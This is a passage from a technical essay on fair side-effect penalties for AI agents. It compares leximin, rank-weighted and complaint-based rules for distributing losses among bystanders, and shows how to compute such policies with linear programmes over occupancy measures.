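where τ is the loss above which someone counts as badly hit and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on n. The first sum is not divided by n, so a serious loss keeps its importance however many other people there are. For the same reason, the rule violates replication invariance, since copying everyone increases the first term but not the second.

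With 100 bystanders, τ = 5 and μ = 0.5, one person's loss of 10 adds 2.5 + 0.05 = 2.55 to the penalty, and so does every further loss of the same size. Reducing a badly hit person's loss by one unit justifies adding about 1.02 units to each of the others' losses, provided those stay below 5. So the rule protects a crowd from small losses about as well as halving weights do, but the penalty for each further victim doesn't shrink. It also ignores ranks, so people with intermediate losses can't reduce the weight on everyone with smaller losses to almost nothing.

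The weight μ has to satisfy both principles. Suppose that relief of α for one badly hit person should justify a loss of β for any number of well-off people, and that gains of α to a share s of the population should justify a loss of β to one person. For a large population, μ must then lie between β/(α + β) and sα/(β + sα). With α = 10, β = 1 and s = 1/2, μ can be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.83. The range is empty if β/α exceeds the square root of s, so the designer cannot choose α, β and s independently.

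The threshold has drawbacks too. If all 100 people lose 4.9, the penalty is 2.45, slightly less than for a single loss of 10. That may be right if 4.9 is a nuisance and 10 is an injury, but the result then depends heavily on where the designer puts the threshold. Above the threshold, the rule simply adds up losses, so reducing eleven people's losses from 6 to 5.9 outweighs reducing one person's loss from 100 to 99. Sakamoto suggests using several thresholds, which would reduce this problem but leave it between any two of them. Another variant replaces the average with a rank-weighted sum, so that the penalty also responds to inequality among the less badly hit.

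### Limited priority without adding up

Perhaps the trouble comes from adding people's losses together. Fleurbaey and colleagues examine a model due to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon that compares complaints instead. A person's complaint against one of two plans is how much better off that person would be under the other, with benefits to the worse-off counting for more. The better plan is the one whose largest complaint is smaller. If the largest complaints are equal, the next-largest complaints are compared.

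This works well on the earlier examples. If we measure complaints by differences in loss, the worst-hit person's complaint against plan B is 0.1, while others have complaints of up to 9 against plan C, so B wins. Between (10, 1, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 4, 4), the largest complaint is 5 against the first plan and 4 against the second, so the second wins. Adding more people with the same complaints changes neither result. The model therefore gives the worst-hit person limited priority, prevents smaller complaints from outweighing that person's larger one, however many there are, and satisfies replication invariance.

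Comparing plans by people's complaints can produce cycles. Fleurbaey and colleagues measure a complaint by the difference between the square roots of a person's benefits under two plans. If each plan is written as the benefits to three people, with larger numbers better, then (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). The cycle arises because a person's complaint about a plan depends on which other plan it is compared with. An agent that maximises a single objective cannot use such a ranking, and an agent that compares plans in pairs could end up with whichever one it considered last.

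Asking only which plans are permissible, instead of ranking them, doesn't help either, because Fleurbaey and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for permissibility. In terms of losses, their example begins with 100 people who each lose 200 and 400 who lose nothing. Each of the next 100 plans reduces the loss of one more of the 100 people by 3 units and adds one unit to the loss of each of the 400. In the last plan, the 100 lose 197 each and the 400 lose 100 each.

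If such relief always justifies such small losses, every plan except the last is impermissible, because the next one is available. Suppose also that, in a group of five, sparing four people a loss of 100 units each justifies an extra loss of 3 units for the fifth. By replication, the last plan is then impermissible because the first is available. An agent that followed both principles could not choose any of the 101 plans.

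Fleurbaey and colleagues also consider a weaker aggregation principle, under which large gains to many people justify a small loss to one person only if the people who gain remain below some level of benefit. A designer could adopt this principle by adding up losses among badly hit bystanders but not letting gains to well-off people outweigh those losses. In the example with 101 plans, the 400 people who lose between 0 and 100 might be too well off for their gains to justify anyone's extra loss, and the last plan would be permissible. The drawback is that the agent would impose a loss of 100 on each of those 400 people to reduce the losses of 100 others by 3 units each.

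## What exactly is ranked: losses or levels, on which scale, expected or realised

Leximin and rank-weighted sums both begin by sorting the bystanders, so their results depend on what the designer sorts them by. Suppose a robot's plan would lower Ana's expected return from 100 to 90 and Ben's from 5 to 2, and the robot can spare only one of them. Ana would lose more, 10 against Ben's 3, but Ben would be left with a much lower expected return.

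If the robot sorts losses, sparing Ana leaves losses of (3, 0) and sparing Ben leaves (10, 0), so both rules spare Ana. If it sorts levels, meaning the returns themselves, leximin spares Ben because the lowest level is then 5 instead of 2. A rank-weighted sum of levels spares Ben only if the first weight is more than 10/3 times the second, because sparing Ben raises the lowest level by 3 and lowers the other by 10. With weights in the ratio 2 to 1, the robot spares Ana.

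The plain sum gives the same ranking for losses and levels as long as nobody gains, because the total loss is then the total of the baselines minus the total of the levels. The choice between losses and levels also makes no difference if everyone starts from the same baseline, because whoever loses most then ends up worst off.

### Losses or levels

The main reason to sort losses rather than levels is that a side-effect penalty is supposed to measure what the agent does to people. The robot didn't make Ben poor, and if its objective rewarded raising the lowest level, it would have a reason to abandon its delivery and help the poorest person in the street. Sorting levels also creates a version of the unavoidable-loss problem. If a third person has a return of 2 whatever the robot does, maximin over levels doesn't penalize the robot for pushing Ana from 100 down to 2.

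Most arguments for giving priority to the worst-off, however, are about how well people's lives go. Applying the same axioms to losses can increase inequality. Suppose Ana loses 10 and Ben loses nothing, which leaves them at 90 and 5. Sharing the loss equally is an improvement under Pigou-Dalton over losses, but it leaves them at 95 and 0, so the gap grows from 85 to 95.

Nagel and Scanlon's idea of minimising the strongest complaint, from the previous section, also provides a philosophical argument for ranking losses. A loss below the baseline can be seen as a complaint that the agent should have left things alone, and the maximin penalty minimises the largest such complaint. A fixed baseline also removes the cycles that affected their model, because a person's complaint against a plan no longer depends on which plan we compare it with.

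But the size of a loss is only part of a complaint's strength, since the model gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If we measure complaints by differences between square roots, as Fleurbaey and colleagues did, Ana's complaint is √100 − √90, or about 0.51, and Ben's is stronger at √5 − √2, or about 0.82. A designer can build this into the penalty by applying a concave function to each return, including the baseline, before subtracting. The penalty still measures what the agent did, but losses to badly off people count for more. The square root works only if returns are never negative.

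Losses can also be measured from the best result each party could have had, instead of from the baseline. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) compares rules for training one prediction model that several groups must share. A "Rawlsian" rule raises the lowest level, an "egalitarian" rule raises the smallest gain over a default, and an "equal loss" rule reduces the largest shortfall from each group's own best possible result. If the robot could have raised Ben's return to at most 50 and Ana's to at most 100, Ben's shortfall is 48 and Ana's is 10. The equal loss rule also favours Ben, but as a side-effect penalty it would treat every failure to help as a harm.

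### Destroying a gain

The loss max(0, bᵢ − Vᵢ) is zero for anyone at or above the baseline, so ranking plans by their losses ignores gains above it. Suppose two neighbours both have a baseline of 10. Under plan X, the robot clears snow from a path on its way, which raises the second neighbour's return to 25. Under plan Y, it clears the same snow but pushes it back when it turns round, so both neighbours end up at 10. The second neighbour is 15 units worse off under Y and nobody is better off, but the losses are (0, 0) under both plans.

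Every rule that uses only these losses ranks X and Y as equal. If Y is one step shorter, the robot chooses Y however large λ is. Leximin and rank-weighted sums with positive weights satisfy strong Pareto over losses, but here they violate it over levels. They also violate weak Pareto over levels, because increasing everyone's gain doesn't change any loss. But if nobody has a lower return under X than under Y, then nobody has a larger loss under X, so these rules never rank Y strictly higher.

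With the initial state as the baseline, the robot can also destroy gains it did not create. If a friend clears the path after the robot sets off and the robot pushes the snow back, the neighbour is no worse off than at the start, so the measured loss is zero, compared with 15 under the inaction baseline.

Alamdari and colleagues also point out that, under their falls-only term, the best plan may cause harm and then do just enough good to offset it. For example, the robot could break a neighbour's fence and shovel the drive as compensation. Once the neighbour is back at the baseline, further help adds no reward.

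A designer could remove the cap and use bᵢ − Vᵢ, which is negative for people who gain. Strong Pareto over these signed losses is the same as strong Pareto over levels, because the baselines are fixed. But under a rank-weighted sum, one person's gain can then offset another's harm. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, taking 10 from one neighbour to give the other 25 has a penalty of (20 − 25)/3 = −1.67, which is lower than the penalty of 0 for leaving both alone. Leximin over signed losses doesn't allow this, and it still ranks X above Y.

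A rank-weighted penalty probably works better if it keeps the cap and subtracts a small fraction of the total gains. With a fraction of 0.01 and the same weights, X beats Y by 0.15, but harming one neighbour by 10 would lower the penalty only if the other gained more than 667.

### What has to be comparable

Leximin over levels needs only comparable levels, while the rank-weighted rules that Sakamoto studies also need comparable differences. Leximin loses this advantage when the agent sorts losses, because sorting losses requires comparing the sizes of changes. Taking the logarithm of every return keeps the levels in the same order, but Ana's loss becomes ln 100 − ln 90 = 0.11 and Ben's becomes ln 5 − ln 2 = 0.92, so Ben replaces Ana as the worst-hit. The argument that leximin is the only reasonable rule when we can compare levels but not differences therefore doesn't support applying leximin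 to losses.

In return, comparing losses doesn't require comparable levels. Adding 50 to all of Ana's returns raises her baseline and her outcome equally, so her loss stays the same. A common unit for everyone's returns is enough for both rules.

Even a common unit may be hard to find. Suppose one cook's reward function subtracts 1 for every second of delay and another's subtracts 1 for every minute. Leximin then ranks a 59-second delay for the second cook as better than a one-second delay for the first, because a loss of 59/60 is smaller than a loss of 1. The mismatch also distorts a plain sum, which gives the first cook's time 60 times too much weight, but under leximin it can give that cook unlimited priority.

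Alamdari and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of *Be Considerate*. They say different agents may earn rewards on very different scales. The designer might correct for this with caring coefficients, which multiply each agent's return, but they expect suitable values to be hard to find in general.

### Caring coefficients inside a minimum

In a sum, a larger coefficient gives a person more protection. In one experiment in *Be Considerate*, three agents try to reach an exit and lose 1 for every step. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the garden's owner a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it also gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. Keeping that agent out of the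 garden is now worth 10 · 20 = 200 to the acting agent.

The formula for the worst-off agent instead takes the minimum, over bystanders i, of αᵢ times bystander i's expected return. The effect of a coefficient in this formula depends on the sign of the returns. Let α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 2.

| Returns of bystanders 1 and 2 | After multiplying | Who determines the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| −10, −10 | −10, −20 | Bystander 2 |
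| 10, 10 | 10, 20 | Bystander 1 |

With negative returns, the larger coefficient makes bystander 2 look worse off, so the agent protects that person more. With positive returns, it makes bystander 2 look better off, so the agent protects that person less. Whether the agent must divide a total loss of 30 or a total benefit of 30 between them, the minimum is highest when bystander 2 gets 10 and bystander 1 gets 20.

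A coefficient of zero is even more misleading. In a sum, it removes a person from consideration. It does the same in a minimum when the returns are negative, but when they are all positive, the zero is always the lowest value. The term then equals zero whatever the agent does, so it protects nobody.

Most of the experiments in *Be Considerate* give a reward of −1 per step, so the returns are negative and a larger coefficient would work as intended. But if the designer gave each bystander a bonus of 20 for reaching the exit, returns of −10 would become 10 and the coefficients would have the opposite effect. Multiplying losses instead of returns avoids this problem. Losses are never negative, so when the penalty is the largest αᵢℓᵢ, a larger coefficient always gives a person more protection and a coefficient of zero always removes them from the comparison.

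### Normalising by what each party could gain

Han and colleagues propose a way to choose the scale automatically. Their paper studies supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, so it involves no agent acting over time. Each group has a baseline error, from a simple default predictor, and a lowest attainable error, from the model that would suit that group best. A group's relative improvement is

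(baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest attainable error),

and the rule maximises the smallest relative improvement. If we multiply a group's errors by a positive constant or add a constant to them, the ratio stays the same.

In one example, the model predicts income in North Dakota from age alone. Age can reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best result gives the non-white group 82 per cent of its possible improvement, but leaves the white group worse off than under the default, at −74 per cent. The relative rule gives both groups 57 per cent. In 26 per cent of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor that Han and colleagues examined, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

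With more than two groups, maximising the smallest ratio can violate strong Pareto, as the maximin penalty does. Han and colleagues therefore add a leximin refinement, but they leave open how to compute it efficiently.

For side effects, the natural counterpart is to divide each loss by the largest loss the agent could cause that person. If the robot could reduce both Ana's and Ben's returns to 0, Ana loses 10 per cent of what she could lose and Ben loses 60 per cent. Ben is then worst hit, although the robot still ranks losses.

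However, this removes information about how much each person has at stake. If the worst the robot can do to one person is delay them by two seconds, a two-second delay counts as a complete loss. If the robot could kill another person but injures them badly instead, their relative loss might be only one half. Both leximin and maximin would then treat the delay as the more serious harm.

The scale also depends on actions the agent never takes. A stronger arm might double the largest loss the robot could cause Ana, which would halve her relative loss under every existing plan and so reduce her protection. Estimation is also difficult. The error bound that Han and colleagues prove is inversely proportional to the smallest attainable improvement, so a party with little to gain can make the whole result unreliable.

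Another scale-free option is to maximise the product of everyone's returns, known as Nash social welfare. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that multiplying one person's returns by a constant doesn't change which plan is best. But this method requires positive numbers, so it works better for benefits than for losses.

### Expected or realised losses

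So far a loss has meant a fall in a bystander's expected return. When chance affects who gets hurt, the designer could instead calculate the penalty separately for each possible outcome and average the results. Suppose the agent can either let a coin flip decide which of two bystanders loses 10, or make each of them lose 6 for sure.

| Plan | Largest expected loss | Average of the largest realised loss |
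|---|---|---|
| A coin decides who loses 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Each surely loses 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ranking expected losses favours the coin, while ranking realised losses favours the sure loss. With rank weights, the coin's realised penalty is 10 times the first weight, so the two methods give different results only if that weight is above 0.6. With equal weights, both favour the coin.

Economists call the two approaches ex ante and ex post, meaning before and after chance has decided. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all follow the axioms of expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle), then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A rule that gives extra priority to the worst-off must therefore break one of these conditions. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015), the ex ante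 approach relaxes rationality and the ex post approach violates the Pareto principle.

The coin example shows a drawback of each method, as a similar example did earlier for rank weights. If we rank expected losses, we reject (6, 6), even though it is the better result whichever way the coin lands. If we rank realised losses, we reject the coin, even though it gives both bystanders a lower expected loss.

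Research on fair reinforcement learning is divided on this choice. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an already trained policy to improve a generalized Gini function of people's expected returns. The paper argues that optimising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is nonlinear. But nonlinearity only explains why the two objectives can differ, not which of them is fair.

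Fan and colleagues optimise expected welfare because they want to avoid policies that are unfair in every episode and fair only on average. They compare a policy that gives 1 to one of two users, chosen at random, and 0 to the other with a policy that gives both slightly less than 0.5. Under the first policy, Nash welfare is 0 in every episode, but the Nash welfare of the expected returns is 0.5, which is higher than under the second.

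How much this matters depends on whether later episodes can make up for earlier ones. If the choice between the coin and the sure loss comes up every day for 100 days, the worse-hit person's total loss averages about 540 with the coin and 600 with the sure loss. Ranking realised totals then also favours the coin, as it does over any period of 16 days or more. The two approaches may therefore agree in the long run for a repeated inconvenience, but a later episode can't compensate someone for a fatal injury.

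### Fair lotteries and Harsanyi's reply

The moral case for looking at expected losses goes back to Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. If society follows the independence axiom of expected utility and is indifferent between giving the good to A and giving it to B, then tossing a coin is no better than either. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

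The same argument applies to an unavoidable loss. If a robot must block one of two doors, ranking realised losses gives it no reason to toss a coin instead of always blocking the same one. Epstein and Segal also mention the trial of a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, in part because this guards against partiality.

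As Epstein and Segal report, Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do not make an allocation fairer. Even if they did, he argued, an artificial lottery would be unnecessary, since chance already determines people's talents and circumstances in "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Nobody thinks a government should shuffle people's genes at random to make their distribution fairer. Epstein and Segal answer that tossing a coin is valuable only between options that society considers equally good. A second lottery may not be an improvement once nature has given everyone a chance.

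A harder objection is that the argument for tossing the coin seems to apply again after the coin has landed. Suppose the coin selects the first bystander to lose 10. If the agent recalculates expected losses after the toss, it prefers to toss again, and then again. If it can't toss again but can still switch to a loss of 6 for each bystander, it switches. Both then lose 6, although the agent chose the coin because their expected losses were only 5.

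Epstein and Segal solve this by still counting the outcome that did not happen. If the agent switches when the coin selects the first bystander but not when it selects the second, the bystanders' expected losses over the whole plan are 3 and 8. Because 8 is worse than the 5 expected under the original plan, the agent keeps to that plan. An agent that replans therefore has to remember the chances it has already given people.

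However, their theorem does not support rank weights. It assumes that a coin toss between two equally good options is strictly better than either whenever people disagree about which option they prefer. Together with the other axioms, this implies a quadratic welfare function. A rank-weighted sum of expected losses violates that assumption. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, losses of (10, 1) and (9, 3) both have a penalty of 7. An even chance of either also has a penalty of 7, because the same person has the larger loss in both.

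Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, also list compromises between the two approaches. A simple one is θ times the penalty on expected losses plus 1 − θ times the expected penalty on realised losses. With maximin and θ = 0.1, the coin gets a penalty of 9.5, which is better than always making the same person lose 10 but worse than a sure loss of 6 for each. The coin would beat the sure loss only if θ were above 0.8. With a small θ, the agent can therefore use a fair lottery when one person has to bear the whole loss, but it still prefers to spread the loss when it can.

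## Computing an optimal policy when the model is known

If a designer knows the transition function and everyone's rewards, one linear programme finds the best policy under a rank-weighted penalty, and a short series of linear programmes finds the leximin policy. A linear programme maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and standard software can solve it. This method works for expected losses, but for realised losses the state would also have to record how much each bystander has lost so far, which quickly makes the model too large.

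Suppose a robot has to bring a crate into an office. If it uses the front door, Ana loses 15, and if it uses the back door, Ben loses 10. Once inside, it leaves the crate beside either Cara's desk or Dan's, and that person loses 4. All four combinations earn the same task reward.

### Occupancy measures

Choosing the action probabilities directly is awkward, because the chance of reaching a state depends on a product of the probabilities at all earlier steps. It is easier to choose how often the agent takes each action. The occupancy measure of a policy,

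x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s.

The agent can only act in a state that it has reached, so the visits to each state must match the arrivals. If d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, this means

Σₐ x(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

Conversely, any non-negative numbers x(s, a) that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′ in s.

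If bystander i receives an expected reward of rᵢ(s, a) when the agent takes action a in state s, then i's expected return is

Vᵢ = Σₛ,ₐ rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a).

This is linear in x, although it is a complicated function of the action probabilities. In *Be Considerate*, the others act only after the agent has finished, but the formula still applies if we count bystander i's discounted value at the terminal state as a reward for the agent's last step.

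The loss max(0, bᵢ − Vᵢ) is not linear because it cannot fall below zero. But a programme that minimises losses can represent it with a variable ℓᵢ and two linear constraints, ℓᵢ ≥ bᵢ − Vᵢ and ℓᵢ ≥ 0. Minimisation then sets ℓᵢ to the larger of the two bounds.

In the office example, let p be the probability of using the front door and q the probability of leaving the crate by Cara's desk. The expected losses are 15p for Ana, 10(1 − p) for Ben, 4q for Cara and 4(1 − q) for Dan.

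### The linear programme for rank weights

The rank-weighted penalty sorts the losses, and a linear programme cannot sort. But we can rewrite the penalty so that no sorting is necessary. Let Lₖ be the sum of the k largest losses, and let wₙ₊₁ = 0. Because the k-th largest loss is Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁, the penalty equals

Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁) Lₖ.

With halving weights for four bystanders, the differences between successive weights are 4/15, 2/15, 1/15 and 1/15. For plan B, with losses of (10, 1, 1, 0), the sums are 10, 11, 12 and 12. The penalty is then (40 + 22 + 12 + 12)/15 = 5.73, as before.

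Each of these sums is the solution of a small minimisation problem:

Lₖ = min over t of [k·t + Σᵢ max(0, ℓᵢ − t)].

Each of the k largest losses is at most t plus its excess over t, so the expression in brackets is never below Lₖ. It equals Lₖ when t is the k-th largest loss. For plan B and k = 2, setting t = 1 gives 2 + 9 = 11, which is the correct value of L₂. Setting t = 0 gives 12, and t = 5 gives 15.

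The whole problem is now to maximise

Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) x(s, a) − λ Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁)(k·tₖ + Σᵢ eᵢₖ)

subject to the equations for x and the following constraints:

- ℓᵢ ≥ bᵢ − Σₛ,ₐ rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) for every bystander i
- eᵢₖ ≥ ℓᵢ − tₖ for every bystander i and rank k
- x(s, a), ℓᵢ and eᵢₖ are all at least 0.

The variable eᵢₖ is the amount by which bystander i's loss exceeds tₖ. The tₖ are also decision variables, and they take the values that minimise the penalty because a lower penalty improves the objective.

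This works only if the weights never increase with rank and the last one isn't negative. Otherwise one of the differences wₖ − wₖ₊₁ is negative, and the solver can raise the objective without limit by increasing tₖ. *Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* (2023) shows more generally that minimising an ordered weighted average over a linear programme takes polynomial time when the weights never increase with rank.

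The ranking adds n² + 2n variables, which is 120 for ten bystanders and 10,200 for a hundred. This is often a small part of the programme. A grid of 100 squares with a robot and one movable object has about 10,000 states, so five actions give about 50,000 occupancy variables. The designer can leave out any rank where two successive weights are equal, because their difference is zero. For example, a penalty equal to the largest loss plus a multiple of the mean needs only k = 1 and k = n.

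In the office, halving weights give p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, with expected losses of (6, 6, 2, 2) and a penalty of 5.2. The best deterministic policy uses the back door and leaves the crate by one person's desk, with losses of 10 and 4 and a penalty of 6.4. Reducing Ben's expected loss by 1 raises Ana's by 1.5, so randomising between the doors helps only because the largest weight is more than 1.5 times the next.

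### Where the programme comes from

*On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Ogryczak, Perny and Weng, 2011) applies rank weights to regrets in MDPs with several reward functions, which may belong to different people. A person's regret is the gap between the best expected return the agent could have given that person and the actual one. The programme above uses regrets if each bᵢ is set to bystander i's best attainable return, which requires first solving an ordinary MDP for each person. The inaction baseline takes less computation, since the designer only has to evaluate the policy of doing nothing.

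Ogryczak and the same two colleagues returned to the problem in *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013). They looked directly for a well-balanced policy, whereas in most earlier work researchers tried to list all the Pareto-optimal ones.

*Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) gives the programme for a simpler problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with vector costs. It attributes the linear form of the rank-weighted sum to a 2003 paper by Ogryczak and Śliwiński. The text defines Lₖ as the sum of the k smallest costs, but the formula needs the k largest. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, using the smallest costs would give (10, 0) a penalty of 2.5 instead of 7.5.

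Giving each bystander a fixed weight is no substitute, as *On finding compromise solutions in multiobjective Markov decision processes* explains for linear combinations in general. In the office, a planner always uses the back door if it counts Ana's and Ben's losses equally, and always uses the front door if it counts Ben's twice as much as Ana's. If it counts Ben's exactly 1.5 times as much, both doors and every mixture of them score the same, so no fixed weights single out the mixture that leaves each with a loss of 6.

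A designer who hasn't decided on rank weights can still rule out some policies. If every Lₖ is at least as small under one policy as under another, the first policy's penalty is no larger for any non-increasing, non-negative weights. Economists call this Lorenz dominance. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, study how to approximate the set of outcomes that are not Lorenz-dominated. Approximation is useful because the number of Pareto-optimal policies can grow exponentially with the size of the MDP.

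### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Most planning methods for MDPs use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end to find the best continuation from each state. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle that an optimal plan remains optimal from every state along the way, but rank-weighted penalties violate this principle.

Suppose the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and two bystanders have already lost (4, 0). The agent must choose between further losses of (0, 3) and (2, 2).

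| Further losses | Total losses | Penalty on the totals | Penalty on the further losses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| (2, 2) | (6, 2) | 5 | 2 |

Counting losses from the start, (0, 3) is better because the second bystander has lost less so far, but (2, 2) is better if we consider only the later state. A planner that works backwards stores (2, 2) as the best continuation, so it never finds the plan with a penalty of 3.75. An agent that replans at each step and discards earlier losses makes the same mistake.

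Recording past losses solves the problem in this example, but not in general. Suppose a fair coin is flipped. If it lands tails, the first bystander loses 8 and the episode ends. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between losses of (0, 3) and (2, 2). The expected losses over the whole plan are (4, 1.5) or (5, 1), with penalties of 3.375 and 4, so the agent should choose (0, 3) after heads. Nobody has lost anything at that point, so the agent has to take into account what would have happened after tails, just as Epstein and Segal's agent has to remember the chances it has already given people.

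The linear programme avoids both difficulties because it optimises the whole policy from the starting distribution. Dynamic programming can also handle the example if the designer decides in advance whose losses get which weight. With 3/4 fixed on the first bystander and 1/4 on the second, (0, 3) counts for 0.75 and (2, 2) for 2, both from the start and from the later state. But the right assignment depends on the expected totals, which depend on the policy. In the office, the right weights also make both doors equally good, so a planner using them could return either door, and nothing would make it mix them in the right proportions.

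### Which policies are enough

The programme's solution is stationary, meaning that the action probabilities depend only on the current state. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy that also uses the time or the past can't do better. This is because any policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary randomised one, and the occupancy measure determines everybody's expected return. The result also holds for monotonic ways of combining the returns that don't use rank weights.

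A stationary policy can also replace a lottery over policies. If the robot tosses a coin in the morning to choose which of two policies to follow all day, a single policy that randomises in each state can produce the same expected losses.

Deterministic policies may not be enough, as the office example shows. This is a drawback because a designer may not want a robot that picks its victim at random. The benefit of randomising also depends on ranking policies by expected losses. With p = 0.4, the largest realised loss is 15 on 40 per cent of days and 10 on the others, an average of 12, whereas it is always 10 if the robot only uses the back door.

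Siddique and colleagues also show that the best policy can depend on the starting state. Their example, adapted from the 2013 paper by Ogryczak, Perny and Weng, has three states, two people and weights of 5/9 and 4/9. The optimal policy moves up twice when starting from the first state, but moving down is better when starting from the second.

This dependence disappears if the agent maximises the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, provided that the MDP is weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other, ignoring states that it eventually leaves for good under every stationary policy. For such MDPs, Siddique and colleagues prove that some stationary randomised policy is optimal and gives the same averages from every starting state. If a policy did better from some states than from others, the agent could travel to the better ones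 and follow the policy from there. They also bound the error from using a policy that is optimal for discounted rewards, and this error vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The average-reward result is not much help with side effects. Long-run averages ignore one-off harm, so breaking a neighbour's window once would not change the average. Irreversible effects also violate the condition on the MDP. For example, an agent that can smash a vase can stay indefinitely in the states where the vase is intact, but cannot return to them after smashing it. An agent with a rank-weighted penalty should therefore plan from the actual start state and keep to the plan. If it has to replan because the model was wrong, it should carry over the earlier expected losses.

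### Leximin in rounds

No single number represents leximin, so its policy usually requires several linear programmes, each of which deals with the worst-hit people who remain:

1. Minimise z subject to ℓᵢ ≤ z for every bystander i.
2. Find the bystanders whose loss is z under every policy that keeps all losses at or below z.
3. Fix their losses at z.
4. Minimise the largest loss among the others in the same way, and repeat until everybody's loss is fixed.

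In the office example, the first round gives z = 6. Neither Ana's loss nor Ben's can go below 6 without pushing the other's above 6, but Cara's and Dan's can both be lower while Ana's and Ben's stay at 6. The second round therefore keeps Ana and Ben at 6 and minimises the larger of the other two losses, which gives Cara and Dan 2 each. Maximin stops after the first round, so it would allow the robot to leave the crate beside Cara's desk every time.

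A bystander whose loss is z in one solution might have a smaller loss in another. The designer can check by minimising that person's loss while keeping the others within their limits. The solver's multipliers, which measure how much the optimum would change if each constraint changed slightly, often make this check unnecessary. A positive multiplier on ℓᵢ ≤ z means that bystander i's loss is z in every optimal solution. These multipliers sum to 1, so at least one is positive. Each round therefore fixes at least one person's loss, and the procedure needs at most n programmes.

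This relies on randomised policies. Suppose that, for every remaining bystander, some policy kept all losses within their limits and brought that bystander's loss below z. Averaging the occupancy measures of those policies would give a randomised policy that brings every remaining bystander's loss below z, which contradicts the first step. Geometrically, the set of loss vectors that are attainable, or worse than an attainable one, is convex.

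The procedure can fail if only deterministic policies are allowed. Suppose the only two policies give two bystanders losses of (10, 3) and (1, 10). The smallest possible largest loss is 10, but each bystander loses 10 under only one policy, so neither has to lose 10. Fixing the first bystander's loss at 10 leads to (10, 3), although leximin prefers (1, 10).

Another version doesn't need to identify anyone. It minimises the largest loss, then the sum of the two largest losses while keeping the largest at its minimum, then the sum of the three largest, and so on. Because the earlier sums stay at their minimum, minimising the next one also minimises the next-largest loss. This version also works for deterministic options if a solver can handle them. It uses the same formula for Lₖ as the rank-weighted programme.

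Working in rounds also lets the designer reduce leximin's dependence on exact ties, by allowing the largest loss to exceed its minimum by a small amount in later rounds. If the agent has to choose one of the original plans B and C, the minimum is 9.9, and an allowance of 0.1 keeps B available, so the second round chooses it. Pairwise comparisons that treated near-ties as ties could form a cycle, but this method always reaches an answer because it measures every plan from the same minimum. The answer depends on which other plans are available, so if a new plan lowered the minimum to 9.8, the limit would fall to 9.9 and rule out B.

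### Leximin from a planner for weighted sums

Some models are too large for a linear programme, even though a good planner can find the best policy for one ordinary reward function. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute a leximin lottery using only such a planner.

The method applies to n people and a possibly enormous set of deterministic outcomes. Each outcome gives every person a non-negative utility, and one gives everyone zero. The method needs a solver that returns an outcome maximising Σ cᵢuᵢ for any non-negative weights c₁, …, cₙ, where uᵢ is person i's utility. With such a solver, it finds a lottery whose expected utilities are leximin-optimal, in time polynomial in n and the solver's running time. The lottery uses only a polynomial number of outcomes. The only guarantee about realised utilities is that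 every outcome the lottery can select is Pareto-optimal.

Allowing lotteries can make a leximin solution much easier to compute. When people's values for indivisible goods add up, finding a single allocation that maximises the smallest utility is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Maximising total utility is simple, because a greedy rule can give each good to the person who values it most. The method of Hartman and colleagues calls this rule repeatedly to find a leximin lottery in polynomial time.

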